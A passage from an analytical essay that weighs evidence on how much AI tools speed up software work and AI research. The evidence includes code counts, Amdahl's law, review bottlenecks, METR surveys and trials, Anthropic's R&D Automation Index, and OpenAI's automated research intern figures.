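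With this method, the gain at the April 2026 level of use was 1.46-fold, well below the raw 2.09. This estimate could be too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and the heaviest users may have been about to produce more anyway. It could also be too low, because AI use was rising across the whole company and the method may remove some of AI's effect as part of a shared trend. When He and colleagues averaged over early and late use and tried several statistical methods, their estimates of the gain ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the lowest were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

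Developers showed little sign of inflating the count to please their managers. Output barely changed when the company announced its goal, but rose when each person began to use AI. Pull requests became larger, not smaller as one would expect if people had split up their work. Working extra days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplished.

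Spending rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The AI tool cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The steep rise in OpenAI researchers' spending on agents could likewise have come with only a modest gain in output.

### Amdahl's law

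Even if Anthropic's engineers really do write useful code eight times faster, Amdahl's law limits how much faster the company's research can go.

Let a project take one unit of time, and let p be the fraction spent on coding. If AI makes coding s times faster, the coding takes p / s. Everything else still takes 1 − p. The new total is the sum of the two, and dividing the old time by the new time gives the law's formula:

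> speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.05, or 0.65, of its original time. The whole project is then about 1.5 times as fast (1 / 0.65). The 40% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Coding as a share of the work | Speedup if coding is eight times faster | Speedup if coding takes no time |
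|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |

Coding would have to be about 86% of the work for the whole project to go four times faster, which is roughly the gain Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves.

For recursive self-improvement, the law also means that repeating the same gain in coding speed adds less to the pace of research each time. Suppose the next model makes coding another eight times faster, or 64 times faster than without AI. With coding at 40% of the original work, the overall speedup rises from 1.54 to 1.65. The first model made research 54% faster, and the second adds only 7%. A laboratory could therefore report ever steeper growth in lines merged while each new model contributed less to the pace of research than the one before. To keep the pace rising, AI has to take over other parts of the work.

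Claude already does some work besides coding, such as running experiments and diagnosing failures, so AI speeds up more of the research than coding alone. Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. In practice, people may switch to projects that suit the new tools. For example, they may test ten rough versions of an idea where they once would have argued over which one to build. A calculation for the old project would miss the value of that change.

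### When review becomes the constraint

The rest of the work may also take longer because of AI. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, review takes 10% and everything else takes 50%. AI makes coding eight times faster but produces code that is 56% longer, and reviewers still read at the same speed. Review then takes 15.6% of the original project time, and the whole project is about 1.42 times faster, compared with 1.54 times if review time had stayed the same.

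The company that He and colleagues studied also had the review bottleneck that Anthropic reported. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

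This may not have made the code worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, would not show up in these measures. AI reviewers can also catch mistakes. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

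Evidence from closer to AI research is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor suitable weight, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But the group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why it is low.

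In open-source projects more broadly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, whose work one would expect to get the most scrutiny.

A merged line used to be some evidence of value because a colleague had usually reviewed it and agreed it belonged in the codebase. If people review a smaller share of changes each year, a merged line in 2026 is weaker evidence than one in 2024, so comparing the two years' counts overstates the gain by an unknown amount.

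### From code to finished software

These faults might not matter much if more code led to proportionally more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They measured output at successive stages of production, from lines of code to the release of a finished version.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then compared how much each developer's output changed from that developer's earlier average. Developers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Adopters of both had a burst of activity, but most of it faded within weeks, while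 the gains from AI tools lasted.

The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own machine, edit files under supervision. The last column shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three combined |
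|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% is based on the commits row. Releases rose by only 30%. The column for interactive agents is especially relevant to Anthropic because the rise in lines is almost the same as Anthropic's. On GitHub, lines increased to 8.4 times their previous level, while commits about doubled and releases rose by 20%.

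Longer code may explain part of the drop from lines to commits, but not the drop from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason is that each stage needs human effort that AI has not replaced. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort required at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for the time to review it, combine it and prepare a release. Their model and estimates imply that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing changed at the later stages.

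Agents did better than this because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move, and the gap between code and releases may shrink as tools improve. Demirer and colleagues warn that the model is highly simplified.

They then looked at whether anyone used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps did not rise either, and those of new Chrome extensions fell. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may have had no more time to discover them, and the data fit either explanation.

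Neither this study nor the one by He and colleagues covers a frontier laboratory. Demirer and colleagues used public code, which leaves out the internal software that makes up most of what an AI company writes. Their estimate for releases also covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI. He and colleagues studied one company that sells customer-support software, and they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit AI spending.

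A laboratory could gain more, because its engineers may get the newest models first and its code is mostly young. The age of the code seems to matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones. An internal research tool also doesn't have to compete for attention in an app store, since the person who asked for it can use it the same day. But after the code is written, someone still has to run the experiment on scarce chips, decide whether to believe the result, and get the change into a full training run. If those stages limit research as much as review and release limit ordinary software, a large rise in code would produce a much smaller rise in usable findings.

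### What the break in the trend can show

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in lines per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and says that lines of code measure quantity over quality. It argues that the trend changed. Lines per engineer were flat for four years, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

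This is a good argument that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic grew and changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024 without any rise in lines per engineer, so ordinary growth is unlikely to explain a sudden eightfold rise. The timing also fits what AI tools could do at the time.

Anthropic adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. This matters because a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). According to HWSW's *Az új kódok háromnegyedét már AI írja a Google-nél*, Google's performance reviews include goals for using AI, so an engineer there has a reason to let AI write code they could have typed just as quickly. Anthropic's engineers have less reason to pad their output, though Claude may still write long code without anyone intending it.

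The break in the trend is therefore good evidence that code production accelerated. It is weaker evidence that research did, because the same bend would appear if most of the new lines were verbose or went into minor tools. Correcting for length gives a rough range for the increase in work. If AI-written changes are 56% longer for the same work, as at the company He and colleagues studied, eight times the lines amounts to about five times the work. If Anthropic's code resembles the GitHub data, where lines rose four times as much as commits, it amounts to about twice the work. If coding is 40% of a project, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of between 1.25 and 1.5 times. This speedup does not account for low-value projects or for AI's help outside coding.

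In October 2026, Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the company's share of AI-written code a relevant measure, and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. In April, Google had said that agents and engineers completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. A completed migration is closer to finished work and a much better unit than a line of code, though a company can choose which migration to mention.

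## Surveys and trials of how much faster people work

Code counts leave out most of a researcher's job. In a survey, people can estimate how much AI helps with their whole job, and in a trial, researchers can time the work rather than rely on estimates. METR did both with the same developers in 2025. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but their recorded times showed it had made them slower.

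### Anthropic's staff poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. METR (2026) reports that the poll took place on Slack. In Anthropic's paraphrase of the question, respondents compared their output with the model to what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model.

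The last condition seems meant to exclude work that people take on only because AI has made it easy, such as the 800 error fixes that Claude shipped in April. It excludes new projects but not new tasks within an existing project. A researcher who would have studied a training problem anyway may now build a dashboard for it and run thirty extra checks, and she has to decide for herself whether those count.

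Anthropic finds the fourfold claim plausible but expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower". It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the subtleties of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It published more about the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that accompanies the model.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but a technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considers this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence and partly from conversations with Anthropic employees, that the true figure is about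 1.55. The author also disputes Anthropic's claim that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of AI progress, and estimates that a fivefold gain would be enough. If both objections are right, Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and the company underestimates how much a given productivity gain would speed up progress.

One reader of the post suggested that the estimates are high because people who have just started using a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and that the model now does quickly. They have not yet noticed the slower tasks that now hold them up.

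In an earlier Anthropic survey, 16 employees estimated their productivity gains from Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. In February 2026, the month that model came out, Dario Amodei guessed in a podcast interview that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%. He may have meant a different quantity, since he was describing a total speedup and the employees were describing their own gains, but the gap shows that a productivity figure means little without a definition.

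### METR's survey

METR tried to supply that definition. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked them separately about the value of their work and how fast they worked.

METR asked respondents in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked them to imagine that their team had to replace them with people of the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" Finally, it asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied that AI increased value by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked about speed instead, as how much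 longer the tasks would have taken without AI, the median was a factor of 3.

Anthropic's earlier questionnaires were less specific. The *Claude at Work Survey* asked how AI tools had affected "your productivity" and offered answers such as getting 0–20% more done in the same time. The March poll asked about output, which could mean either the amount of work or its value. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think about how long their present tasks would take without AI. If so, the fourfold estimate should be compared with METR's threefold speed figure, and the remaining difference could easily be due to Anthropic's staff having a better model.

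The wording also affected answers within METR's survey. METR designed two questions to give matching answers. Someone who says that last month's value would have taken two months without AI should also say that one month without AI would have produced half the value. The answers differed meaningfully, so part of the range from 1.4 to 2 comes from how people understood the questions.

METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well.

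The sample was also unrepresentative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts did. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average.

Respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The apparent steady acceleration relies on a recollection for the first figure and a forecast for the last. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when their staff get more done.

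### Why one person can have three different uplifts

People can correctly estimate how much time AI saves them and still misjudge how much more valuable their work has become. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains this by separating the tasks a person did before AI ("old tasks") from the tasks they choose once AI is available ("new tasks").

Suppose an engineer splits a 40-hour week equally between documents and pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so she completes 20 documents and 4 pull requests. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but does not help with documents. She still splits her week equally, and now completes 20 of each.

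Her old tasks would now take 24 hours instead of 40. Her new tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, since the 20 pull requests alone would have taken 100. To compare the value of the two weeks, we also need to know how much an extra pull request is worth to her. METR uses this formula:

> value = √(documents × pull requests)

With this formula, each additional pull request adds less than the one before unless she also writes more documents. The value of her week rises from √80 (about 8.9) to √400 (20). Without AI, she would have needed about 89 hours to create that much value.

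| What we hold fixed | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (20 documents, 4 pull requests) | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
| Value of the new week | 89 | 40 | 2.2 |
| New tasks (20 documents, 20 pull requests) | 120 | 40 | 3 |

A researcher might truthfully answer in a survey that last week's work would have taken her three weeks without AI. Her work could still be only 2.2 times as valuable as before, because without AI she would never have spent three weeks on that mix of tasks.

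*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering. If people divide their time to get the most value from it, the uplift in value is at least as large as the uplift on old tasks and no larger than the uplift on new ones. Economists have long known the same result for the cost of living, where the measured effect of a price change depends on whether economists price the goods people used to buy or the ones they buy now. The ordering can fail if people misjudge which tasks AI speeds up, since they may then spend more time on the wrong ones.

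The gap between value and speed is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). Four hours on a website of little importance are therefore enough to bring a survey answer close to the fourfold estimate at Anthropic.

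When Claude Opus 4 was one of its most capable models, Anthropic surveyed its staff and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Epoch AI uses AI judges to estimate engineers' effort, and treats the implied time savings as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

### The 2025 trial

Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, paid at $150 an hour, to work on projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects in advance, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

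In most data on AI use, developers chose when to use it. They may have used it mainly for easy tasks, which would have been quick anyway, or for difficult ones, which would have been slow. The trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally difficult on average.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. According to Fortune, the result surprised both the researchers and the developers.

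The developers misjudged how long their work took, and Cadillac tasks cannot explain this error. METR notes that AI did not seem to change which tasks the developers did, so the change in their speed was probably close to the change in the value of their work. To METR's knowledge, no other study has collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

The developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (119 / 80). If respondents to later surveys made the same error, the fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff would be about 2.7, and the twofold uplift in METR's survey would be about 1.3. These corrections are uncertain because nobody has tested whether the error stays the same across tools and people. Some of the slowdown also came from inexperience with AI, and most of Anthropic's researchers now have that experience.

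The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used AI from early 2025 on code they already knew very well, where a tool helps less than on an unfamiliar project. The more lasting finding is that skilled people can finish dozens of tasks with a tool without noticing that it slows them down.

### The follow-up and the refusal to work without AI

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 to find out how newer tools had changed the result. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR again assigned tasks at random but lowered the pay to $50 an hour.

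This time AI seemed to help. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR considers the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

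Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 5% less time with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the nine short tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 38 hours to about 19, or by about half.

For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. But the trial may understate the increase in the value of their work by much less than it understates the speedup. If the developer would never have attempted the 20-hour task without AI, the 18 hours "saved" are a poor measure of what the task was worth.

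Some developers in the trial were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Coding agents made time harder to measure, because developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running and weren't sure how many hours to report.

The refusals are some evidence that AI speeds up work, since people who turn down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI must like the tools or expect a lot from them. One participant compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But the developers in the first trial also expected to be faster and were wrong.

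METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and others in which the researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part.

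### Inferring uplift from how people spend their time

Another way to estimate uplift is to look at how people choose to spend their working hours. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies this idea to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI has not helped with the other half, and that code and other work combine the same way as the pull requests and documents in METR's example. Under these assumptions, the uplift in value is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

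Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same inputs because it assumes the project stays the same, while researchers in Kwa's model write more code when coding gets faster. The 1.8 is therefore the uplift on old tasks, and the 2.8 is the uplift in value. The uplift on new tasks would be 4.5 (0.5 × 8 + 0.5), fairly close to what Anthropic's staff reported. If Kwa's assumptions hold, the staff may have judged their time quite accurately and still have overstated the value of their work by about 40%.

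Kwa's estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If code were useless without a matching amount of planning and discussion, researchers could do at most twice as much of everything, even if coding took no time. They would then have no reason to write more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so they presumably found some use for the extra code.

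This argument relies on people spending their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that coding with AI may simply be more fun, and he gives examples of barely useful code at METR, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. He thinks poor choices about time probably distort the count more as AI's uplift grows.

Kwa's estimate also needs correcting because AI-written code is longer. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI allowed, and they added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). When Kwa corrects for this and for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, his estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. He still thinks the true uplift is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. With 2.5 instead of 4, Cunningham and colleagues' gain per index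 point would fall from 9% to about 6%.

Kwa cites a formula that accounts for compute as well as labour, under which an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes research and development only about 1.8 times as fast. He also quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the effect on the company's overall progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling.

### A survey used as evidence of low risk

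In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

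METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and it pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, which matters when so few people are surveyed. A small sample can also miss a view by chance. If a tenth of a company's staff believe that a model can do some dangerous task, a random sample of 15 people has about a one in five chance of including none of them.

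METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A researcher can honestly say that a model could not replace her, even if it doubles her speed. She may think first of the parts of her job that the model gets wrong, just as someone estimating a speedup may think first of the parts it does well. Self-reports can therefore understate AI's contribution as well as overstate it, and a company that relies on them could miss a real acceleration.

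METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key fields, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any of those fields since its release. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone.

METR published a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. For future surveys, it recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and different framing. Based on work on its own survey, METR also suggested asking managers how much more value their employees produce, since managers already have to judge whether AI tools are worth their cost.

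## Automation scores that laboratories give themselves

Survey answers depend on memory and opinion, but AI companies also have records of the work itself, including agents' logs, staff messages and internal documents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing estimates, based on their internal data, of how much of their research AI does. AI models also do much of the grading for Anthropic's estimates.

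### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale of autonomy from Epoch AI. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

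The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Suppose a training run has become slow. At AL3, an engineer might ask Claude to plot memory use, then compare two versions of the program, then write the fix she has chosen. At AL4, she would ask it to find out why the run is slow and fix it, and she would then check the result. At AL5, Claude would notice the slowdown itself, decide what to do, and test and deploy the fix without anyone asking.

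Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of the work without leading it. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

This is a large rise in six months, but it may partly reflect a change in how people use Claude. An engineer who used to give five detailed instructions may now trust Claude with one general request. Her work then moves from AL3 to AL4, even if Claude could have handled the general request in February. People usually come to trust a tool because it works, so better models probably explain much of the change. But people can also be slow to trust a model with work it can already do, and then come to trust it quickly. The index would then rise faster than the model improved.

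The percentage also depends on what counts as Anthropic's R&D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff did 100 pieces of work in February and Claude led one of them. By August they do the other 99 as before, but have added 34 small projects that Claude leads, such as dashboards and clean-up jobs. Claude now leads 35 of 134 pieces, or 26%, without having taken over any more of the original work. Claude's 800 error fixes in April may be an example of such added work. Weighting each piece by importance would help, but someone would have to judge importance.

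Written records may also favour AI, because an agent leaves a full record of what it did, while two researchers who drop a bad idea over lunch may leave none.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. If it meant that people no longer had to spend time on 26% of a project, they would finish it about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise its work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

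### Coding sessions graded by Claude

Anthropic's June article *When AI builds itself* had already used Claude to judge Claude Code sessions. Claude counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic reports a 76% success rate in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

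A judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging, especially if both are versions of Claude. Suppose Claude writes a program to compare two training methods but accidentally includes some of the test questions in the training data. If the judge also misses this, the remaining evidence is that the program runs and the user hasn't complained. The user's silence is weak evidence, because the user may not have noticed the mistake either.

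A judge that is equally lenient with both models would understate the improvement, though. Suppose it passes every success and also a quarter of the failures. The reported rise from 26% to 76% would then correspond to a true rise from about 1% to 68%. Leniency raises the weaker model's score more because that model has more failures to pass by mistake.

The rise would be misleading if the judge became more lenient over time, or if failures became harder to see. The second is quite likely, since better models make fewer crude errors, such as programs that crash, and their remaining errors tend to be subtle. If the judge caught every failure six months earlier but only half of them in May, the true success rate in May was 52%, which is double the earlier rate but well short of the reported near-tripling.

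Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less often for a year. This evidence comes from people's behaviour, so it does not rely entirely on the judge. But staff may also be supervising Claude less closely, much as reviewers did at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic used a similar method to compare Claude's research judgement with that of its own researchers. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out,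 judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

There were 129 of these moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human's choice had room for improvement, and it says the comparison is not like-for-like, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A fairly ordinary chess player could find a better move in most positions where a grandmaster had blundered. To compare the two players, we would also need the positions where the grandmaster played well.

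In a footnote, Anthropic reports that at 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would win overall depends on how common detours are. If one decision in ten is a detour, the rate is:

> 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

Out of 100 decisions, the model would do better on about 6 of the 10 detours and on 18 of the other 90. For it to do better on half of all decisions, about 68% of them would have to be detours, and researchers who took detours that often would make little progress.

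The 24% is a rough estimate. Nobody has published how often researchers take detours, and the 20% is for the models in general, so Mythos Preview may have done better. Many everyday decisions are neither detours nor especially strong moves, and a model's chances on these probably lie between the two results.

The judge also has information on how the researcher's choice turned out (the detour failed, the strong move worked), but it can only estimate what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. This probably raises the models' score in the first group and lowers it in the second, so the true difference may be smaller than the gap between 64% and 20%.

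Anthropic included the second group to check whether the judge was biased. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have done so in both groups, so the 20% rules out that bias, but not a smaller preference for Claude in close cases.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either percentage alone because the models were tested on the same kind of selected moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, but its size is uncertain because each percentage has a sampling error of roughly 8 points in either direction. Anthropic calls the result an "early signal" that AI is getting better at the judgement calls that research requires, which seems fair.

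A model whose suggestion beats the human choice only 24% of the time could still be a useful adviser. If a researcher can recognise the better suggestions, she can use those 24 out of 100. If the model made all 100 decisions itself, most would be worse than the human's. The test therefore supports using Claude to assist researchers much more than it supports letting Claude run an investigation alone.

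### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In that month, it announced that it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the system as able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or release a system.

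OpenAI chose both the goal and the definition, and "can carry out" leaves room for many failures and a lot of human help. A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed at or needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. This is compatible with OpenAI's milestone, which allows for human direction, but few people would guess that rate from the word "intern".

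Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

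With differences this large, a change in what people delegate can raise the average success rate even if the agents do not improve. If researchers give agents only monitoring tasks and code for running models, and monitoring grows from 20% to 50% of the total, the average rises from 36% to 52% even though the rate for each type is unchanged. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes could explain part of its improvement. Sorting tasks by length does not solve this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

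#### Spending, agents and compute

OpenAI also publishes figures for how much its researchers use agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI calculates these figures at list prices, which are what a customer would pay and may be far from what the work costs OpenAI. Doubling those prices would double the figures without any change in the research.

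Another unit is the "agent-workday", eight hours of continuous work by an agent. An agent that takes twice as long over the same task therefore adds twice as many agent-workdays. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Infobae dates the start of this rise to May and specifies calendar days. In September, OpenAI had used a different denominator, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so comparing 3.1 with 5.7 directly would underestimate the increase.

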